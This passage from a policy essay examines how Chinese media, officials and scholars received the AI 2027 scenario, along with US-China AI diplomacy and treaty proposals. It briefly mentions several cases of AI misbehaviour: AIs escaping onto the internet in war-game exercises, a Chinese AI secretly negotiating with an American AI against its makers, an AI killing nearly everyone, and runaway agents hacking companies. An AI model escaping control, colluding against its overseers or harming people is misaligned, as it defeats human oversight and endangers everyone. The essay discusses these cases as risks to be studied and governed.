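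Plan A can't reverse whatever effect *AI 2027* has already had on policy, and people who remember the earlier story may never see the plan. 80,000 Hours says that millions of people have read *AI 2027*. There seems to be no comparable figure for Plan A, which is also harder to sum up than a story about a stolen AI. It did get some attention beyond specialists. Axios had an early look at it, and Semafor reported that it had already drawn criticism from people who want AI to develop faster. A fair comparison would need readership figures for both texts at the same length of time after publication.

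### A theft story without a race

A writer could warn about theft without making it a Chinese attack. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) identifies 44 ways to steal research secrets and proposes five levels of security based on the attacker's capability. A company can use such a list without deciding which country to fear most. A scenario could begin with a missing file and several suspects, such as China, Russia, a criminal gang and a rival American company. The White House would have to decide what to do before it knew who was responsible, as real governments often must after a cyberattack.

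The threat could also come from the AI itself. In three or four of Kokotajlo's exercises, an AI escaped onto the internet, and the governments responded by agreeing to shut down most of the world's AI data centres. The theft in *AI 2027* leads to cyberattacks instead. The company loses control of a powerful AI in both cases, but an escaped AI endangers both countries, while a theft looks like a victory for one of them.

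*AI 2027* could also have branched at the theft, instead of eight months later. In one version, the President would order the cyberattacks. In another, he would tell Beijing that he knew about the theft and offer talks on keeping such models secure. Readers could then judge whether the race followed from the theft or from the American response. The group could also report how often each response occurred in its exercises and how often it led to a deal. Harms requested something close to this in 2025.

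A scenario could also reverse the roles and have American agents steal a Chinese model. This wouldn't be far-fetched, since Chinese companies and standards bodies already worry about weight theft. American readers might then more easily see why a government that felt threatened by the theft would speed up its own programme, and why its rival would take that as proof of hostile intentions.

If the authors believe China is the most likely thief, these changes would make the forecast less honest by hiding that belief. A vague culprit might also make the story duller. They could state the probability they assign to each suspect and still tell the story about the most likely one. Researchers could test whether the culprit's identity matters by running a survey experiment with three versions of the theft chapter, in which the thief is China, a criminal gang or an escaped AI.

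## How did Chinese media and readers receive AI 2027?

Chinese technology writers began covering *AI 2027* within a day of its release, and their work has probably reached more than a million readers in mainland China. Few attacked the scenario, but many left out China's part in it, including the theft, the race and the Chinese leader who offers to pause. Readers who found the full version often complained that it was biased against their country.

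### The first four days

Two members of the forum LessWrong, jeanne_ and eeeee, posted a study of the earliest reactions, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, at the end of April 2025. They searched news outlets, video platforms, forums, microblogs and personal blogs, and used the AI tool Deep Research to find more. They concentrated on 4–7 April, just after the scenario came out, and analysed nine items in detail.

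| Item | Platform | Known reach in April 2025 | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article by AI Era | WeChat, Sina Finance, The Paper | Unknown | Missing from the timeline |
| Discussion thread | Zhihu, a question-and-answer site | 155,480 views | Debated at length |
| Walkthrough by 7okis | Bilibili, a video site | 105 views | Mostly kept |
| Extract from an interview | Bilibili | 844 views | Stops before the section on China |
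| Post linked to Peking University | Weibo, a microblog | Unknown | Race mentioned briefly |
| Post by Liu Wei | Personal blog | Unknown | Kept, including the theft |
| "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article" | Juejin, a blogging site | 24 views | Kept, including the theft |
| Post by Liu Pangpang | Tencent News | One like, one comment | Only China's "awakening" |
| Summary on Yumiok | Personal blog | Unknown | Missing |

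Five of the nine items mention the rivalry between the US and China, and four leave it out. The study describes audience engagement as low across the board, but the Zhihu thread had about 160 times as many views as the other three items with known view counts combined. Only Sina Finance and The Paper know how many people read the AI Era article on their sites.

Several of the nine writers also seem to have copied from one another, since they describe the 71-page scenario as 76 pages long. If an early article left out China, later ones could have repeated the omission without anyone thinking about politics.

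### A timeline without China

AI Era (新智元), which has millions of followers on the messaging app WeChat, announced in its headline about AI 2027 that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027 and turn humans into NPCs, the background characters in video games. The article appeared first on WeChat, then on the financial site Sina Finance, and finally on the state-run news outlet The Paper.

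It included a timeline with eight entries, running from late 2025 to December 2027. The timeline goes from automated programming in early 2026 to job losses late that year, omitting the summer in between, when China's leadership commits to AI. It also says Agent-2 was created in March 2027, a month after Chinese spies steal that model in the original. In the last entry, Agent-5 is consolidating its power and humans have only months left to control their future. A reader would learn that AI might take over, but not that each government had kept going because it feared the other.

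The interview extract on Bilibili is harder to interpret. Somebody uploaded the first 46 minutes of a three-hour conversation between Dwarkesh Patel, Kokotajlo and Alexander, with Chinese subtitles. The missing part includes the section "Race with China", and jeanne_ and eeeee checked that the account had not posted it separately. They took this as a sign of editorial preference. But the missing part also includes a discussion of whether superintelligence could transform science, which is hardly a sensitive subject in China. The uploader might have stopped translating after the first quarter. AI Era's timeline is better evidence of a deliberate choice, because its author removed the Chinese events but kept the events before and after them.

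Whatever the uploader's reason, the cut also removed the section on misalignment, so viewers of the extract saw the case that AI would advance very quickly but not the discussion of why it might turn against people.

### The thread on Zhihu

On 4 April a Zhihu user asked what others thought of AI 2027. At least 36 people had answered by 7 April. Many objected to the portrayal of China as the antagonist. One found it "full of anti-China sentiments" and asked why former OpenAI staff should hate China when, by this user's figure, 28% of the company were Chinese immigrants.

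Users such as Hu Yiming placed *AI 2027* within an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" around OpenAI. They accepted that AI might progress rapidly but questioned the scenario's assumptions about alignment, its treatment of chip controls and whether it was wise to keep AGI closed. Two others called *AI 2027* semi-science fiction and suspected that it was meant to influence American policy. Gyges and other Western critics have made similar criticisms. A user called Arima Kana was also critical, but took the forecast more seriously because some of Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true.

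Some users went further and responded to AI 2027, a story written as a warning against escalation, by saying that China should "reunite with Taiwan" or take a harder line with the United States. Marcus had warned that plots like this one would feed the fears of hawks in both countries, and these comments are the closest thing to evidence that he was right about China. The evidence is weak, because people who write such things under an article about AI may have believed them for years.

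### The writers who kept the theft

Liu Wei's blog post was the most thorough of the nine items. He told his readers that, in the scenario, Chinese intelligence steals an American model's weights, China falls behind anyway, and Chinese AI betrays its makers in secret negotiations with American AI. His only precaution was to call China "East Big" (东大), a thin disguise. He also raised problems he thought AI 2027 had overlooked, such as the supply of energy and data. The study raises the possibility that he lived outside China, because he used the blogging service WordPress, which is difficult to run there.

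His account follows the race ending as far as October 2027 but leaves out the slowdown ending, so disaster seems inevitable. The Bilibili creator 7okis instead explained most of the early Chinese scenes and the slowdown ending, in which America wins, though without the details of the protests against the Chinese government. He didn't cover the race ending, in which racing kills nearly everyone, and told viewers to look it up themselves.

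The post on Juejin retold the scenario most faithfully. It covered the theft, Taiwan and both endings, and it explained that competition pushes the two countries to cut corners on safety even after they see signs of misalignment. By 18 April only 24 people had viewed it. The writer had titled it "A Science Fiction Article". jeanne_ and eeeee think the label made it safer to discuss sensitive subjects. The writer may also have sincerely considered the scenario science fiction, as some people on Zhihu did.

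The Weibo post mentioned the race but not the theft. Its writer insisted that the scenario was not science fiction, noted briefly that geopolitical pressure makes it hard to slow down, and called for a wider discussion about the future people want.

### A larger count, a year later

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical, analysed a much larger body of coverage during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (Duff, 2026) covers 61 mainland sources on four Western texts: *AI 2027*, *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy* (which argues that states may deter one another from building superintelligence) and Amodei's essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

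His figures suggest that *AI 2027* did attract attention in China. He found more than 20 items about it and estimated their total readership at over a million. By then, Zhihu discussions of it had nearly 200,000 views. He found 13 items about *Situational Awareness*, with a readership in the hundreds of thousands. It drew a second wave of attention about a year after publication because Aschenbrenner's hedge fund was making so much money.

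Of the items on *AI 2027*, 60% mentioned competition between the United States and China. That is close to the five in nine items from the first few days, but the two studies overlap, so the second does not fully confirm the first. Across all four texts, 43% of items mentioned the competition, almost always in passing.

Duff calls the coverage serious and sympathetic. He found that 85% of the sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on what they were summarising. This shows that most Chinese writers were willing to pass on an American forecast without mocking it or treating it as hostile propaganda, though not that they agreed with it.

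### Three articles from 2026

Later coverage followed a similar pattern. *AI末日论*, an April 2026 article about predictions of AI doom by Zhang Jiaxin of the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, opens with the extinction scene from *AI 2027*, in which Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone to make room for solar panels and robot factories. Zhang describes Consensus-1 as an improved version of its own predecessors and leaves out that American and Chinese AIs created it together.

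The summary changes the hopeful ending even more. In Zhang's version, countries could reduce the danger by putting more resources into regulation and safety research. *AI 2027*'s slowdown ending does include more safety research, but it finishes with an American-backed coup in Beijing. Political caution could explain these changes, but Zhang also quotes the British journal *Nature* and may have taken the summary from there.

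In August the portal NetEase (网易) carried a long, admiring article about AI 2027 by the business site ChinaVenture, *AI最恐怖的预言，一步步成真了* ("AI's most terrifying prophecy is coming true, step by step") (2026). The writer praised Kokotajlo's break with OpenAI, explained how AI 2027 measured computing power, and called the scenario a thought experiment by people who knew the industry.

According to the ChinaVenture article, *AI 2027* predicted that in mid-2026 China would overcome its shortage of computing power, build a top-tier model and be drawn into a dispute over distillation. In the original, DeepCent still trails OpenBrain that summer, and Chinese intelligence is planning to steal model weights, not distillation. China does better in ChinaVenture's version and is accused of a lesser offence. The writer may have been protecting readers' feelings, or may have confused the forecast with the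 news, since American companies were accusing Chinese ones of distillation in 2026.

AI Era returned to the subject on 12 November, after the authors brought forward their forecast for AI that can replace the best human researchers. 新智元's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) quotes Kokotajlo as feeling fear, sadness and anger. It reports the authors' estimate that AI was speeding up AI research about five months earlier than in their scenario, and it separates the figures that outsiders can check from those that depend on Anthropic's confidential data. The article mentions OpenBrain but not DeepCent or China. This omission means less than the one in 2025, because an article about the pace of research has less need to mention a theft. But the article shows that AI Era takes the forecast seriously enough to explain its methods in detail.

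### Who took China out?

The early omissions have at least three possible explanations. Writers may have censored themselves, because platforms can delete accounts for posting about forbidden subjects. Editors or publishers may have had their own rules. Or officials may have told them what to leave out. jeanne_ and eeeee think self-censorship is likely for most of the posts, but leave all three possibilities open for the article on Sina Finance and The Paper.

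Their study can't show why an article left out China, because they worked from published items. The article would look the same whether the writer was nervous, an editor cut a paragraph or an official called. To find the reason, they would have needed to interview the people involved or compare drafts.

AI Era published its article on WeChat less than a day after *AI 2027* came out. That left officials little time to issue instructions about this scenario, though AI Era may have been following standing rules. Duff says AI Era's own post left out China, so the cut probably came before Sina Finance or The Paper had the text. He too thinks individual writers and editors made most of these choices.

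He also offers a more mundane explanation, that Chinese technology readers are more interested in new technology than in geopolitics. A column in Taiwan's Business Weekly, which the columnist posted in English under the LessWrong study, gives this some support. Writing outside the mainland's censorship, the columnist warned that governments and companies racing to beat their competitors could lose control of AI. The column did not mention the theft or China's part in the race, though perhaps only because it was a short summary.

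Lack of interest can't explain everything, though. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay but cut the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Cutting one paragraph from such a long essay saves readers almost no time. A recruitment firm that translated the same essay replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". Those choices look like political caution, and some of the writers who covered *AI 2027* were probably cautious too.

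The government seems not to have censored the scenario. In April 2025 people in China could open the *AI 2027* website without special software, even though it describes a coup against the Party. The study suggested that so few people had noticed it that censors saw no risk of unrest, and several commenters thought the censors had not yet got round to blocking it. Both explanations became less convincing once Duff found that all four texts were apparently still accessible in 2026, after much wider coverage. Another commenter had proposed that the censors could tell a prediction from a recommendation and saw some value in letting people read a warning that concerned China too.

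jeanne_ and eeeee hoped that censorship might reveal what Beijing thinks about AGI. If Chinese leaders came to see it as a national security priority, they might block foreign forecasts, restrict discussion at home and promote an official message. By this test they had not done so by May 2026, when Duff saw no coherent state narrative. But the test could easily mislead. A government worried about losing control of AI might want its engineers to read these warnings, and would then have a reason to leave them online.

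### Does the theft put readers off?

One commenter on the study blamed the scenario's repeated references to China "stealing weights". In this reader's view, Chinese people react to the phrase at once, see the text as more "China bad" noise and become less likely to reach the broader argument. The phrase also offends their pride in an industry that had just produced DeepSeek. The commenter thought a story in which Chinese labs competed with good models of their own would have worked better.

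This is one reader's opinion, and the evidence only partly fits it. The complaints on Zhihu show that the portrayal of China annoyed many people, but the study does not report that they objected specifically to the theft. Some commenters discussed alignment and compared the scenario with the work of Aschenbrenner and Amodei, so they had evidently kept reading. Anyone who stopped reading at the theft probably would not have joined the discussion, so we can't tell from the thread how many people stopped there.

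Most of the harm to the warning may come from cuts to the scenario. *AI 2027* warns that AI might escape human control and that a race makes this more likely. The first warning has reached Chinese readers through AI Era, many smaller outlets and a state newspaper. Duff considers this valuable in itself, because developers who have read about the danger are less likely to build powerful AI without thinking about it. Citing Sheehan's research, he adds that Chinese academics, journalists and company researchers follow foreign debates and bring them into the regulatory process, so a modest specialist readership could matter.

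The second warning depends on having two countries in the story. Without both, the disaster looks like a technical failure that better engineering could prevent, and a Chinese reader has no reason to think that Beijing and Washington would have to stop together. Cutting China also removes the Chinese safety researchers and the leader who listens to them, the characters most likely to win that reader over. Someone who read only AI Era's timeline would not know that the Chinese government tries to stop the race in this supposedly anti-China story.

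## How have Chinese officials and experts, and other countries, responded?

Chinese officials have repeatedly answered American accusations of AI theft, but they seem to have left discussion of the theft scenarios to journalists and bloggers. Scholars in China and elsewhere discuss the idea of a race more freely, but they too are usually responding to American policy rather than to a particular scenario. These responses are therefore only indirect evidence about the scenarios, though they show how Beijing interprets American talk of theft and whether that talk has made it less willing to cooperate.

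### Denying theft, defending distillation

In April 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told federal agencies that actors based mostly in China were distilling American models on an industrial scale (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). The Chinese embassy in Washington called this "pure slander" (PC Gamer, *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*). Its spokesperson, Liu Pengyu, said China attached great importance to protecting intellectual property (Michigan Public, 2026).

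In September, three US agencies accused six Chinese companies by name. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, but said she had not read the specific reports (Global Times' *US should refrain from making unfounded accusations against China, says FM* (2026)). The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* notes that her response addressed none of the allegations against individual companies, including the claim that teams had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk.

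The commerce ministry gave a fuller reply the same day, reported in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless, but also said that distillation was common among AI companies everywhere and that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. These defences don't fit together easily, because if distillation is normal, there is less reason to deny that Chinese companies did it. The ministry seems to be disputing the word "theft" more than the facts. Xinhua's report includes no reply about false accounts, which are a large part of Anthropic's complaint.

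China had a lot to lose by admitting anything. In July Bessent had threatened companies that carried out covert, large-scale distillation with sanctions and a place on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. That would effectively end an AI lab's access to the United States without a licence, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Beijing would probably have denied the accusations whether or not they were true, so its denials are weak evidence of what the companies did.

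The commerce ministry said Washington wanted to preserve an American monopoly on computing power and data. An analysis of the Kratsios memo from Fudan University in Shanghai concluded that the United States wanted to keep global access to advanced AI in line with its own interests. East View Press reported that experts who spoke to People's Daily Online dismissed American claims about Chinese AI as "old wine in a new bottle". Mao used a similar image in November, after Britain's National Cyber Security Centre called China the most sophisticated cyber challenge Britain faced. She accused Britain of pouring the new wine of suppressing Chinese AI into the old bottle of cyberattacks (Global Times' *China expresses ‘serious concern’ over UK's unfounded ‘cyber challenge’ claims* (2026)).

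Chinese officials already regard such accusations as an excuse for holding China back, so even an accurate theft story might confirm their view. But the accusations have not ended diplomacy. In the same statement in which it threatened countermeasures, the commerce ministry offered "constructive and professional discussions" on AI, and about two weeks later Xi and Trump agreed to hold them.

### Beijing's own proposals

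The two governments described that agreement differently. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) called it a dialogue on artificial intelligence, about benefits as well as risks. Beijing evidently wanted to discuss more than how to prevent a disaster, and later called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

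According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), Ding Xuexiang, one of China's seven top leaders, warned against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, more than two months before *AI 2027* came out. Before the May 2026 summit in Beijing, Xie Feng, the ambassador to Washington, suggested a "race to the top" on safety and said the two countries should "check brakes before setting off". AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* took this to mean that China might discuss a wider range of dangers than Bessent, who had emphasised keeping powerful models away from non-state actors.

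China's larger ambition is to establish global rules for AI. It launched a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 published an action plan for global governance three days after Trump's plan for winning the race (Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action*). A year later, 29 countries founded the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai. The members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026).

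In his speech at the launch, published as *Full text*, Xi (2026) said that AI must always remain under human control and that its development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". He also asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept". If they agreed, the United States would find it harder to justify its chip controls. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training programmes and seminars over five years, and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. These offers are useful, and they would also win China friends and customers.

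According to a summary of his work, the Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects American and Chinese AI to compete fiercely for those customers. He thinks third countries may be the decisive battlegrounds, and he urges China to join the contest. A country could compete for markets and influence in this way without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Still, Di's argument shows that Beijing's appeals to the rest of the world can serve rivalry as well as cooperation.

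Beijing's motives are also unclear when it talks about controlling AI. After reports that China might limit foreign access to its open models, one contributor to DigiChina's *Forum* on Xi's speech couldn't tell whether the government was worried about misaligned AI or about Chinese know-how leaking abroad, which would be much like the American worry.

### The founders of China's safety network

In *AI 2027*, Chinese safety researchers help persuade the General Secretary to fear AI. They have real counterparts, including the group of prominent experts who launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 and presented it as China's equivalent of the British and American AI safety institutes. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) tell its history in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drawing on dozens of interviews.

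Andrew Yao is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. He told a conference in Shanghai in 2024 that people had found a way to create a species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a 2023 statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and has told the UN Security Council about that risk. Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council, co-wrote an article in the journal *Science* that warned of an irreversible loss of human control. Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who is close to the association, has called for cooperation on safety despite geopolitical tensions.

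These experts take the danger of superintelligence as seriously as many scenario writers do. Zeng also co-led a report on AI governance with Ó hÉigeartaigh, the best-known critic of the race story. According to AI Safety in China, the report discusses losing control of AI as it approaches superintelligence and mentions threats to "even human survival". So someone can believe that superintelligence may be possible and dangerous while denying that China is racing to build it.

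The experts' influence on their government is harder to judge. Singer and colleagues find it credible that the association has official support, and think a 2025 speech by Xi may reflect its members' ideas. But the association's main job is to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it doesn't test advanced models itself, although some of its member organisations do. Singer and colleagues suspect the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions, and say economic growth remains the leadership's immediate priority.

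A country with an AI safety movement may still be racing. After interviewing Brian Tse, who runs Concordia AI in Beijing, the host of The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* wrote that China didn't sound like a country racing towards superintelligence, citing its growing number of safety researchers and its national standards that address loss of control. But the leading American companies also employ safety researchers while competing to build the most powerful AI.

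### What Chinese scholars say about the race

Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University, has made the most direct Chinese case against race framing. She argues that it hides how closely AI development in the two countries is connected, gives people the wrong incentives on safety and increases mistrust. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from her centre, she adds that if officials treat every advance as a gain for one country and a loss for the other, cooperation on safety becomes politically difficult just when they need it most.

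She is especially worried that a government might mistake a malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. OpenAI's runaway agents hacked American companies in July 2026. If they had broken into a Chinese company instead, Chinese officials could easily have blamed the US government, particularly if they already expected American cyberattacks like those in *AI 2027*.

Her colleague Sun Chenghao would like the two countries to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" instead of technological competitors. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University describes a paradox in which each country seeks security through a technological lead, but both may end up less secure. These arguments closely resemble those of Western critics such as Katzke and Futerman.

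Qi Haotian's essay on military AI, in the same collection, is more critical of both governments. China says it does not want an AI arms race, but Qi writes that neither country is willing to look weak, so each new deployment by one puts pressure on the other. Qi says they could "win the race but lose security". Qi thinks fear is only part of the explanation, because both countries also hope to use AI to shift the military balance in their favour. At least for weapons, this contradicts the idea that the race exists only in Americans' imagination.

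In an essay on AGI in the same collection, Lu Chuanying of Tongji University says the United States concentrates its resources on breakthroughs in the most advanced models, while China spreads computing power, data and practical uses through its economy and doesn't bet on a single route to AGI. Lu also claims that Chinese strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI. That is difficult to reconcile with the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, unless Lu distinguishes AGI from the "general-purpose" AI in the Chinese text. Lu calls AGI a "strategic asset" that requires long-term coordination by the state. The essay supports those who doubt that Beijing is rushing to build superintelligence, but suggests that China could still be preparing for a long contest.

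Political constraints may have shaped all this work. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Party officials and that research priorities stay in line with national goals. A scholar who believed China had a secret superintelligence project would have trouble saying so in print. But Yao issued his warning in Shanghai, not just to foreigners, and Qi's criticism of both countries goes beyond the official position.

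None of these scholars was replying to Plan A, and they made most of these arguments before it came out in July 2026. Their earlier views suggest they would like its aim but doubt it would succeed. In May, Xiao called a "sweeping cooperation framework" unrealistic and recommended narrow projects, such as exchanges on safety testing and joint exercises. Sun expected distrust and the difficulty of verification to keep the two countries from being open about their most sensitive military systems in the near term.

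Cai set conditions that Plan A would only partly meet. She said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States had written alone. Plan A's inspections apply equally to both countries, which should help. She also wanted talks to focus on high-risk uses and not use security as a reason to restrict civilian AI, open models and scientific exchange. But Plan A would track nearly every AI chip, which would affect a lot of civilian work.

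### Bystanders in someone else's story

In *AI 2027*, the United States and China decide everyone else's future. America's allies learn about the most dangerous AI from a leak, and their summits fail to stop it. Critics object that such a story leads readers in other countries to think they have no part to play. It may also lead American and Chinese readers to think nobody else matters. But the scenario does not present the allies' exclusion as a good thing, since their ignorance removes one of the few outside checks on OpenBrain.

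When WAICO opened, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His complaint was about global AI governance in general, not about any scenario.

Direct responses from other countries appear to be few, and the clearest come from outside government. A course at Denmark's Aalborg University assigns *Situational Awareness* as required reading and describes it as one of the most hawkish mainstream views of AI governance. Students consider whether its author's investment fund should affect how policymakers judge his arguments, then decide what Denmark should do. Denmark can't compete in an AI race alone, so it might side with the United States, work with the rest of Europe, stay neutral or specialise. The course gives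 equal attention to the risks for Denmark of accepting and of rejecting the race framing, and pairs the essay with a reading that treats AI as an ordinary technology.

The column in Taiwan's Business Weekly also responded directly to *AI 2027*. Its author had particular reason to worry about a race, because in the story the US and Chinese governments move military forces around Taiwan, which has no say in what happens. An article from Australia's Lowy Institute discusses race talk more generally and questions the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb, which was clearly decisive in the Second World War. It also quotes the suggestion that Americans should talk about "winning the future", which would include building power stations, reviving manufacturing and helping people use AI.

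Other countries have had more influence in reality than in *AI 2027*, where Britain's AI safety institute appears mainly as a body that is kept uninformed. Britain, which has no leading AI company, held a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, mainly on the risks of the most advanced AI, and invited China despite considerable controversy. The United States, China, the European Union and 25 other countries joined Britain in acknowledging that such AI could cause catastrophic harm. Britain and the United States also announced their safety institutes there, which Singer and colleagues say encouraged Chinese experts to set up their own.

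But a bigger role for other countries would not necessarily calm the rivalry, because some governments would bring their own suspicions of China to any negotiation. Britain's warning about Chinese hacking came from its own cyber agency, and Australia and the Czech Republic have banned DeepSeek from government devices.

### Who would write the rules?

A treaty between Washington and Beijing could fail if it left out other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, but nobody enforced the deal in other countries, a developer in one of them would probably catch up within a couple of years. The agreement they propose would cover the whole world.

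Under Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would be the first members of an executive council, which could later admit other countries with power or leverage over AI. Countries that joined the plan would gain security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, while those that refused might face economic sanctions. The council would stay small so that it could update the rules quickly as the technology changes.

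The treaty would ban training any new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek used for R1. Training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. A university in Brazil or Kenya might therefore have to admit inspectors under rules its government had no part in writing. That government might still prefer this to an uncontrolled race, but the complaint about bystanders would apply to the treaty as well as to the story.

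Chinese experts disagree about how large a role other countries should have. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank, argued in May 2026 that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards an effective system. Cai said that global governance must not become a closed club and must include the Global South. Sun wants the two countries to set an example without forming a "G2". He suggests they start with their 2024 agreement to keep nuclear weapons under human control, ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt it, and then take it to the United Nations. This would give other nuclear powers a real decision to make, but it would do little for countries without nuclear weapons until the issue reached the UN.

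WAICO has the opposite weakness to MIRI's council. It gives many countries a seat, but the United States, which has the most powerful AI, is not among the founders that Xinhua names, and Trump opposes global rules that might constrain AI. Taiwan would be difficult to include in either body. It makes most of America's AI chips, the kind of leverage MIRI's council is meant to recognise, but Beijing claims the island as part of China and would be very unlikely to accept it as a member.
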